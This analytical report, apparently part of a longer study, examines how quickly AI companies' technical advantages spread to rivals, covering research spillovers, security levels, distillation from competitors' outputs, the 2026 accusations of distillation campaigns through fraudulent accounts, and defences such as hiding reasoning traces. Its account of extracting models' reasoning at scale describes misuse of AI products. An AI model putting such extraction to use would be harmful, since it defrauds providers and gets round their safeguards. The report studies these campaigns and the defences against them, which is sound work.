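Firms can know about an innovation well before they use it. In *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, Adams, Clemmons and Stephan used the most common delay before a citation to measure how long scientific papers took to influence later work. Between firms, this delay was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These delays are much longer than Mansfield's partly because they include the time needed to do new research and write it up.

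Companies in that period did not expect secrecy to protect them for long. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked 650 research managers in 130 industries to rate ways of protecting an innovation from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). For new processes, being first scored 5.1 and gaining experience faster than competitors 5.0. Secrecy scored lower, and patents scored lowest, with 3.5 for preventing copying and less for earning royalties. The managers' main complaint about patents was that competitors could legally invent around them. Secrecy worked better for processes than for products, which companies have to show to customers.

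AI companies should probably find training methods easier to protect than models, because a method is a process and a model is a product. Reasoning training is an exception, since o1's behavior revealed much of the idea behind the method.

Later studies estimate how much firms gain from each other's research. To decide which firms are likely to learn from one another, economists compare their patents:

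closeness of firms *i* and *j* = (*Tᵢ* · *Tⱼ*) / (|*Tᵢ*| × |*Tⱼ*|)

Economists score how close two firms are in technology by comparing the shares of their patents in each of 426 technology classes. Firms with the same mix of patents score 1, and firms with no classes in common score 0. If one firm has all its patents in computing and another has half in computing and half in chemistry, they score 0.71. To measure the research a firm could learn from, economists multiply every other firm's stock of past research spending by its closeness score and add up the results. They then test whether the firm does better when this total rises, while separately allowing for the harm from direct competitors' research.

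*Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry* (Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen, 2013) found that research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. Using data up to 2015, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) estimated that additional research returned 57.7% a year to society and 13.6% to the firm. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3% when firms with similar technology spend 10% more on research. The true effect may be smaller, because the estimated effect on market value fell by two-thirds when Lucking and colleagues used changes in tax credits to separate cause from coincidence.

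These results support the idea that innovators keep only part of the benefit of their research, but they don't show how long an AI company can stay ahead. They measure the benefit in money rather than capability or time, cover many industries, and rely on patents, which are a poor record of what AI companies keep secret.

Mansfield's figures are easier to compare with AI. If OpenAI decided to develop reasoning models by November 2023, competitors would on average have found out between November 2024 and May 2025. OpenAI announced o1 before then. Mansfield found that details took about a year to leak, but DeepSeek published a detailed method of its own four months after the o1 announcement. This is only one case, but there are reasons to expect AI secrets to spread faster in general. AI researchers publish a great deal, many of them live in the same few cities, and rivals can test a new model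 on the day it comes out. A rival with enough chips can also try a method without building a new factory.

### What developers do to slow the spread

OpenAI showed users of o1 only a summary of its reasoning, which kept competitors from reading the full text or training their own models on it. Competitors could still use reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek used it to train R1-Zero to reason without any examples to imitate.

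Companies also publish less than they used to. Wang told Schneider and Hauser that outsiders did not know GPT-4's size, and that Anthropic published a lot about interpreting models but nothing about how it built Claude. He said Google DeepMind still published many papers but did not release the models they described. Publishing less probably slows universities and small companies more than the other leading developers, which can hire one another's staff.

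Employment contracts can delay leaks where the law allows. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used non-compete agreements of up to a year for some staff in Britain. A year is longer than most of the leads described earlier, so an employee's knowledge could be out of date before a competitor could use it. In California, companies depend more on confidentiality agreements and lawsuits. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiring xAI employees to obtain trade secrets, which OpenAI denied. Such lawsuits can't undo a leak, and they are easier to win if an employee copied files than if the employee only remembered an idea.

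Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security, each of which adds to the one before:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of new measures | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Software that detects intruders | Very small |
| 2 | A professional hacker with up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive work only with teams that need it; exit procedures for staff | Very small |
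| 3 | Ten professionals with up to $1 million, or an insider | Separate groups for each secret; monitoring of staff behaviour; no personal devices | Noticeable |
| 4 | A state-backed team of 100 with up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet; two people to approve access; travel restrictions | Changes how the company works |
| 5 | A top state operation with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion | Shielded buildings; security-cleared staff; no remote work; possibly living on site | Severe |

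The main principle is to divide knowledge so that no one person can reveal all of it. The report uses the example of an imaginary Dr. Chen, who prepares training data and wants to know how another team's training recipe works. At level 3, she receives only a summary of how different mixes of data affect the recipe's efficiency. At level 4, two members of the other team must approve her request, and her copy carries a hidden mark that would identify it if it leaked. At level 5, she doesn't know who is on the other team.

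Strict separation protects the recipe but makes Dr. Chen's work harder, because it prevents researchers from combining ideas from different areas, which is often how they make progress. The specialists largely agreed about how much the highest levels of protection would reduce productivity, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth that loss. Some measures would also take years to prepare and might need government help.

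Nobody has measured how much security slows research, but if it slowed a company's research by 10%, the company would lose about five weeks of progress a year. It would come out ahead of its rivals only if security set them back by more than that. The trade-off is worse if competitors in the same country skip the precautions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He calls the problem a tragedy of the commons, because the United States would benefit if all its companies accepted the delay, but each has a reason not to.

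### How much the secrets are worth

Aschenbrenner estimated that keeping their methods secret could give American AI companies an advantage over Chinese ones equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets at the time, with hardly any background checks or internal barriers. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless security improved.

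He also thinks companies could protect these secrets. Perhaps only a few dozen people need to know exactly how a breakthrough works, even if many more know the general idea. He points to trading firms such as Jane Street. Employees of such firms told him they could give away their employer's entire advantage in an hour's conversation, yet the firms stay ahead. But trading firms don't sell the public access to their strategies, whereas AI companies let millions of people, including competitors, use their models.

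Buck thinks that AI companies currently have few important secrets. He estimated that seeing public information and rumours from about 2.5 months in the future would be as useful to him as working inside a leading company, and the company employees he asked gave a similar median estimate. The important secrets about methods that he names are the Chinchilla results, reasoning training, and OpenAI staff's early discovery that more reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains. Negative results like this last one may be unusually easy to keep secret because no product reveals them, and learning about one can save a rival from an expensive mistake.

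Much of the difference between the two estimates comes from the time they cover. Aschenbrenner assumes that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 a year. At that rate, a company that was 2.5 months ahead in its methods would be only 1.27 times as efficient as its rivals. It would need a two-year lead to be 10 times as efficient and a four-year lead to be 100 times as efficient, though he allows for other improvements that would shorten these times somewhat. A large advantage therefore depends mainly on whether a company can keep its discoveries secret for years while it makes new ones.

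The two writers also mean different things by value. Buck was judging how useful inside information would be for his own work, making AI safe. A trick that made training 30% cheaper could be very valuable to a competitor, yet Buck might learn almost nothing about safety from it. His estimate is therefore weak evidence about the commercial value of secrets, although he argues separately that companies have little "secret sauce".

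His evidence is that open-weight models aren't far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. Aschenbrenner had predicted that the gap would widen considerably unless secrets leaked. The measurements in the previous section show open-weight models about four months behind on average in 2026, and further behind on private tests. This doesn't settle the dispute, because a small gap could mean that the secrets matter little, that they leaked, or that other developers found the same methods themselves or trained on the leaders' outputs.

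A commenter on Buck's post believes that companies have kept many trade secrets from the wider research world, but that far more information passes between the leading companies than from them to open-weight developers. If so, a secret could give OpenAI little advantage over Anthropic and still help both stay ahead of everyone else.

Buck expects inside information to become more valuable if AI greatly speeds up AI research. A company that was clearly ahead would then have less reason to release its best models and could use them internally to extend its lead. If it withheld them, competitors would have no product to study and might not know there was anything to copy.

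## Training on a rival's outputs

A rival that can use a leader's model can learn from its answers without knowing how the leader built it. The rival sends the model many questions, collects the replies and trains its own model, the student, to write similar ones. Most people in the industry now call this distillation, though the word originally had a narrower meaning.

### How distillation works

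The newsletter Interconnects traces the original meaning to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean. A language model gives every possible next token, or piece of text, a probability and then draws one. In strict distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities of the stronger model, the teacher. At each position in the text, the training procedure reduces

loss = −Σᵥ *p*(*v*) · ln *q*(*v*)

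where *p*(*v*) is the teacher's probability for token *v*, *q*(*v*) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens are plausible, the teacher gives them 60%, 30% and 10%, and the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The loss is 0.99. It reaches its minimum, 0.90, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal all these probabilities, so a competitor has to use the looser form and train on the text alone. If the teacher writes the first token, the loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92, and the student learns nothing about the other two. Over many samples, the teacher writes the three tokens 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time, so the average loss is the same as in the strict form. The student can therefore get the same information from text, but it needs more samples than it would with the full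 probabilities.

Distillation weakens leads that come from larger training runs and leads that come from new methods. A rival's model can learn from the leader's outputs even if the rival has not matched the leader's training run or discovered its secret method. For example, a model can learn to reason from worked solutions even if its developer has never used reinforcement learning.

### The models distilled from R1

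DeepSeek provided the best public test when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. Epoch AI estimates that the examples averaged around 5,000 tokens, for a total of 4 billion. Epoch AI classes the training as strict distillation, but DeepSeek's paper describes ordinary fine-tuning on the written examples.

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
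|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The extra training took very little compute. At six operations per parameter per token, one pass through the examples with the largest student takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/4,000 of the compute used to train R1. But this student does nearly as much computation per token as R1, and Alibaba had already pretrained it. DeepSeek's examples added reasoning to a good base model but could not have replaced that model.

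As the students got smaller, their scores fell much faster on some tests than on others. The 1.5-billion-parameter student kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but less than half of R1's score on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would earn 25%.

### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI estimated from these student models that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score. The reduction was several-fold on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI considered the large gap between these estimates a reason to distrust both as guides to general ability.

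The saving on MATH looks so large partly because the test is too easy for these models. The 32B and 7B students are less than two points apart on MATH but 17 points apart on AIME, a harder mathematics test. When scores are close to the maximum, a small student appears to have caught up with a much larger model. The training examples also suited the test, since about three-quarters of them involved reasoning. A few billion tokens can teach a student how to work through problems, but the facts needed for science questions come mostly from pretraining. Some of the saving also comes from reasoning training in general, because a model without it would need far more pretraining to reach the same mathematics score.

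Epoch AI looked for cases in which a student model kept about 95% of its teacher's performance across many subjects. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training recipe, so sixfold is an upper limit on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than their teachers, and people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do considerably worse on some other benchmarks, especially those that test recall of facts.

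Epoch AI tentatively guessed from two cases that distillation reduces the compute needed across a broad range of tasks several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. One case saves data and the other saves parameters, so they don't convert neatly into a single number. The Epoch AI writer would be "pretty surprised" if a student model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same breadth.

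### Reinforcement learning still has to be done in house

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on Olmo, writes in Interconnects that a developer training a reasoning model needs that model's own attempts at each problem and can't substitute another model's. Generating these attempts takes up most of the compute in this kind of training, he notes. He adds that training on a stronger model's text sometimes makes the model being trained worse for reasons that are hard to predict, so developers have to experiment to find out which data helps.

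A leader's model can still make reinforcement learning easier by generating tasks or grading answers. A student model can also surpass its teacher. Lambert recalls a period when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was ahead of its larger Opus model, which he attributes largely to good distillation from Opus inside the company. A follower that combines a rival's outputs with its own reinforcement learning could in principle overtake the rival if it had enough compute.

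### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI had complained about DeepSeek since early 2025. In February 2026, it wrote to the House of Representatives' committee on China, saying it had seen signs of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek to distill frontier models" from OpenAI and other American companies, according to Defense One (2026).

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its reply. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It said it had identified the companies from network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

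Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven Chinese companies and gave much higher figures for some of them. All the figures are minimums.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
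| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

These counts don't directly measure how much training data the companies gained. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot used some exchanges to serve their own customers, secretly passing their requests to Claude and showing them its replies, although the companies also saved exchanges for training. Z.AI used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up material it had already collected.

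None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story. The evidence comes mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete with the accused companies. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips and used the February announcement to argue for them. It wrote that the rapid progress of these Chinese companies depends "in significant part" on American models and therefore doesn't show that the controls have failed.

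### The American and Chinese governments

In a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). He promised that the administration would share information with American companies and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios accepted that the distilled copies lack the originals' full capabilities. ASIS International reported that he was concerned they could appear comparable on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost.

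A day before the memorandum, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would require the government to investigate such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. The State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments as well.

The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest claim in a joint advisory in September (2026), which names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy, "not merely a supplement." Parts of the advisory are hard to reconcile with other evidence. It lists Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 a month before Claude 3.7 came out and seven months before GPT-5 did. The agencies may have meant later updates to R1 and V3. They also write that Moonshot took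 significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic wrote in its September report that Moonshot's campaign targeted the Opus models.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that the ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In July, it had said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. If a model is open-weight, anyone can distill it without an account.

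*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not put Chinese developers of open-weight models on the Entity List over distillation. The list restricts exports to named organisations. Congress was considering bills to stop federal agencies from using Chinese models. The Senate's version of the defence bill would also cover models substantially derived from them, including through distillation.

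### Hiding the reasoning and restricting access

Developers have so far done more than the government to make distillation harder. They mainly try to protect the model's full reasoning, because it is better training material than a final answer. Anthropic trained student models on outputs from Claude Opus 4.8, according to a Chinese news report, 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The report doesn't give the student's score before this training, so it is unclear how much of the benefit the summaries removed, and a student may still have learned a good deal from them.

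In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated from early evidence that harvested data had fallen by around 90 to 99% after the company restricted how new customers could edit earlier parts of a conversation, added software that detects attempts to extract reasoning, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. OpenAI described its own defences in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra.

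These defences have drawbacks. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away paying distillers, whose traffic ran to trillions of tokens. O’Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need to see it, because it often gives the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong. The defences also work less well if only some companies adopt them. Anthropic says Z.AI stopped trying to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic’s best public model, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company’s model because their safeguards were weaker.

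A developer can go further and keep a model from the public. In September, Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use. But restricting access loses sales, and according to Interconnects, no leading company is likely to stop selling access to its models soon. If the leaders release only weaker models, followers can still distill those, but will have to close the rest of the gap by other means.

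### How much of the catching up distillation explains

Distillation contributed little to the two best-known cases of catching up. Google and Anthropic matched GPT-4 with training runs of roughly similar size. DeepSeek's case is more disputed because OpenAI accused it of extracting o1's hidden reasoning to train R1. But R1-Zero came within two points of R1 on AIME through reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek could have used copied reasoning to make R1 more readable, and its pretraining data could have included OpenAI's text, but neither would explain most of R1-Zero's improvement during reinforcement learning.

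The 2026 volumes make a larger contribution plausible. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect, but that Moonshot's and MiniMax's could amount to 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model's post-training meaningfully. Olmo 3's comparable dataset had 20 billion. DeepSeek's exchanges may matter more than he thought. At the exchange length implied by his upper estimate, they come to almost 4 billion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen students, although those students had no earlier reasoning training and DeepSeek's own models did. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of what DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

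The measured lags allow a rough check. For a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods, the formula from the first section gives the expected lag without distillation. If the real lag is shorter, something has saved the follower compute, and the table shows how much.

| Measured lag | Saving needed if effective compute grows 12-fold a year | Saving needed if it grows 50-fold |
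|---|---|---|
| 4 months (open-weight models, early 2026) | 4.4-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 7 months (Chinese models, average to the end of 2025) | 2.3-fold | None |
| 9 months (open-weight models on private tests) | 1.6-fold | None |

The first row matches Epoch AI's guess of a several-fold saving, but it probably includes some tuning to well-known benchmarks. The other two rows allow only a modest saving. If followers' methods are worse than the leaders', distillation could be making up for that too, and the true saving would be larger. These figures are consistent with distillation shortening the lag by some months or hardly at all. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the public record "does not yet show how central" distillation is to any one company's work.

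Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against distillation between August and November 2026, which may provide better evidence of how much it matters. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so it could have collected most of the training data before the defences were strengthened. Models that Chinese companies train in 2027 will have had much less access to the leaders' reasoning. If they fall further behind, distillation was probably important. However, the American rule on renting chips abroad took effect in the same autumn and could also widen the gap.

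## Methods that pay off most at large scale

Some methods make every training run more efficient by about the same factor. Others are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the run. A follower with less compute than the leader may therefore gain less from a scale-dependent method, even if the method is public.

### How a shared method can widen a gap

Researchers judge pretraining by the model's loss, its error in predicting text. Part of this error is unavoidable, and the rest falls as a power of compute, *C*. Suppose the avoidable part falls as *C*^(−*a*) with an old method and as *C*^(−*b*) with a new one, where *b* is larger than *a*. Let *C* = 1 be the amount of compute at which the two methods do equally well.

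A developer that uses the new method with compute *C* reaches a loss of *C*^(−*b*). To do as well with the old method, it would need an amount of compute *C*′ that satisfies

*C*′^(−*a*) = *C*^(−*b*), which gives *C*′ = *C*^(*b*/*a*)

The compute-equivalent gain is *C*′ divided by *C*:

gain = *C*^(*b*/*a* − 1)

If *b*/*a* = 1.2, a leader with *C* = 10⁶ gains a factor of about 16 and a follower with *C* = 10⁵ gains a factor of 10. The table gives their effective compute, measured in operations of the old method.

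| Who uses the new method | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 million | 100,000 | 10 |
| Only the leader | 15.8 million | 100,000 | 158 |
| Both | 15.8 million | 1 million | 16 |

The follower still benefits greatly from copying the new method, but the gap between the two developers ends up larger than it was at the start. A developer whose training runs are smaller than the crossing point would get better results from the old method.

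The new method puts the leader's model further ahead on any given day, but it doesn't lengthen the follower's delay in months. If both developers' compute grows *g*-fold a year, their effective compute grows *g*^1.2-fold once they use the new method. The follower then needs ln(10^1.2) / ln(*g*^1.2) years to reach the leader's current level, which equals ln 10 / ln *g*, the same as under the old method.

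A ratio of 1.2 is modest compared with the one in *Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026), which describes a content recommendation system whose scaling exponent is 2.08 times its predecessor's. At that ratio, a tenfold gap in compute would become a 120-fold gap.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

A 2024 study led by Anson Ho estimated that better methods made language model pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examines which methods were responsible.

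They began with ablations, experiments that change or remove one component of a model at a time. They measured how much compute each version of a small Transformer needed to reach a fixed loss. Most components, such as the optimiser that adjusts the parameters, made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Published estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

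Gundlach and colleagues then trained both designs at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size, whereas a Transformer can refer back to every earlier token in its input. The avoidable loss fell as follows:

| Design | Exponent |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 |
| Transformer with early components | 0.089 |
| Transformer with modern components | 0.093 |

The switch to the Transformer changed the exponent considerably, but the later refinements hardly changed it. With the early Transformer, *b*/*a* is 1.33, so a tenfold difference in Transformer compute is equivalent to a 21-fold difference in LSTM compute. The fitted curves for these two designs cross at about 3 × 10¹² FLOP. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as a typical compute budget for 2023, the formula above gives a gain of about 1,400-fold, compared with their own figure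 of about 1,300-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues split that figure into a factor of 352 for the new design and a factor of 3.7 for a better way of scaling it up. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI had advised developers to spend most of their extra compute on larger models. For a run with 100 times the compute, their rule implies a model 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as much text. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 implies about ten times as much of each. The 2020 rule wasted little compute in small runs, but the waste grew with scale. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule is worth a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and more than 40 at 10²⁵, although they don't know how closely developers followed either rule.

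Other improvements contribute another factor of 2.6, which brings the total to a factor of about 3,360. An earlier version of the study, whose abstract Gundlach and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, accounted for a factor of 6,930. In both versions, scale-dependent changes make up nearly 90% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

These results make it harder to measure the growth rate of *A*, the efficiency of methods, in the formula for how long a lead lasts. Suppose a company makes no further discoveries and trains larger mixture-of-experts Transformers every year. Its methods appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers, on the study's assumption that mixture of experts always brings a twofold gain. Part of what analysts count as growth in *A* may therefore come from growth in *C*, and a follower whose compute stands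 still would not get that part of the improvement.

### How far to trust the experiments

The study's main weakness is that its runs were small. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. Anson Ho of Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the study extrapolates across about five orders of magnitude. Small errors in the exponents can change the result a great deal over that range. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860, though scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it.

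The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and hardly any time learning how to scale LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the difference.

The LSTM experiments didn't test training data, which may have mattered more than model design in recent years. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined model recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. This is consistent with the LSTM results, because Patel and Han's earliest recipe, GPT-2, was already a Transformer, so their comparison excludes any gain from replacing LSTMs. They warn that runs as small as theirs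 could miss gains that appear only at scale. Careful filtering may help small models most, since large models have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

Researchers disagree about whether new designs can still change the exponent. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that general features of current language models determine it, so better designs and data only shift the curve. The near-identical exponents of the early and modern Transformers support this view. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, report that design changes can alter the exponent, with the largest changes coming from model growth, which enlarges the network during training. A 7.4-billion-parameter model trained this way matched a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with about a twentieth of the compute,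 and the advantage grew with scale. If others reproduce this in larger runs, model growth would be a published method that still helps the largest developers most.

Gundlach and colleagues may even have understated how much depends on scale, because they treated mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two other papers that estimate a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The estimates differ, but in both papers the gain increases with compute.

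### What it costs to discover a method

Compute may also help a developer find such methods. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a serious problem, so its value became clear only as models grew. Josephson thinks laboratories with the most compute have an advantage because they can run experiments large enough to reveal such benefits.

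Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the pace of AI progress, objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He adds that progress in methods hasn't slowed even though few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s, more than most outsiders can get.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the most systematic evidence on how much compute it takes to develop new methods. It lists 36 pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they built on. Barnett used the original papers to estimate how many operations the experiments required and how fast the hardware was.

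| Innovation | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (divides text into tokens) | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to run part of a Transformer) | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO (spreads training across many chips) | Negligible | 50,000 |

The Transformer experiments ran on a single machine with eight chips and took about 1/500,000 of the compute used to train GPT-4. The method with the largest known scale-dependent gain therefore took little compute to discover, which counts against Josephson's argument. The Chinchilla correction fits his argument better. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that finding the error required a series of very large runs, and that the error mattered little until developers were training at that scale.

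Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to dramatically slow progress in methods. Researchers could have developed about half the innovations with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with hardware no faster than eight H100s. He also thought American export controls were unlikely to slow this progress in rival countries, which already have enough chips for such research.

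Barnett's figures cover only published experiments, so they omit failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and the secret methods of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. Among innovations that required a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the typical innovation would take 10²⁴ FLOP, and Barnett accepts that a compute limit at that level could slow research.

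Barnett also counts every innovation equally. A researcher with eight chips might invent half the methods on the list but gain little from them at that scale. Forethought calculates from Gundlach and colleagues' earlier figures that methods became 21,400 times as efficient between 2017 and 2025 for developers whose compute grew with the industry's, but only 155 times as efficient for those who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Limits on the size of training runs could therefore restrain capabilities more than Barnett's count suggests, even if invention continued.

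Researchers with little compute might also look for different methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers may have found so many methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up their runs at the time. If compute stayed scarce, they might find more methods that work well in small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

A method that works much better at large scale is also hard to keep from rivals with plenty of compute. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, researchers could hardly have missed it, because even a badly built one might have beaten an LSTM by a factor of 100, compared with 1,000 for a well-built one. By the same reasoning, a company that keeps such a method secret should expect large rivals to rediscover it before small ones do.

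### Spending on experiments

Companies spend far more on research than Barnett's figures for published experiments suggest. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI's spending with figures from two Chinese developers' stock market filings.

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
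|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.AI (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

Besides the final training runs for their released models, OpenAI, Z.AI and MiniMax spent money on experiments, synthetic training data, basic research and models they never released. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on this other work, roughly 24 times as much as Z.AI and 41 times as much as MiniMax. These ratios compare spending rather than computation, and experiments generally use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

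A follower that already knows which ideas work should be able to skip many experiments and put a larger share of its spending into final training runs. MiniMax's share is consistent with this, but Z.AI's is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models. These three companies therefore provide little evidence that followers save much on experiments.

The differences in compute among the leading American developers are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI could use computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s and xAI 615,000, the least of the five companies it covers. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training that year. A method with *b*/*a* = 1.2 would widen the 2.8-fold gap between the two companies to only about 3.5-fold. Such methods should therefore widen the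 leading American companies' lead over developers with a tenth of their compute more than they widen the gaps among those companies.

### Reinforcement learning becomes a scaling contest

In January 2025, knowing how to train a reasoning model was enough to produce a competitive one. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning run for R1-Zero cost about $200,000. OpenAI had already used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning in o3 as in o1. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that if tenfold increases continued every few months, reinforcement learning would use as much compute as the largest training runs within about a year. Its growth would then have to slow to the general rate of about fourfold a year.

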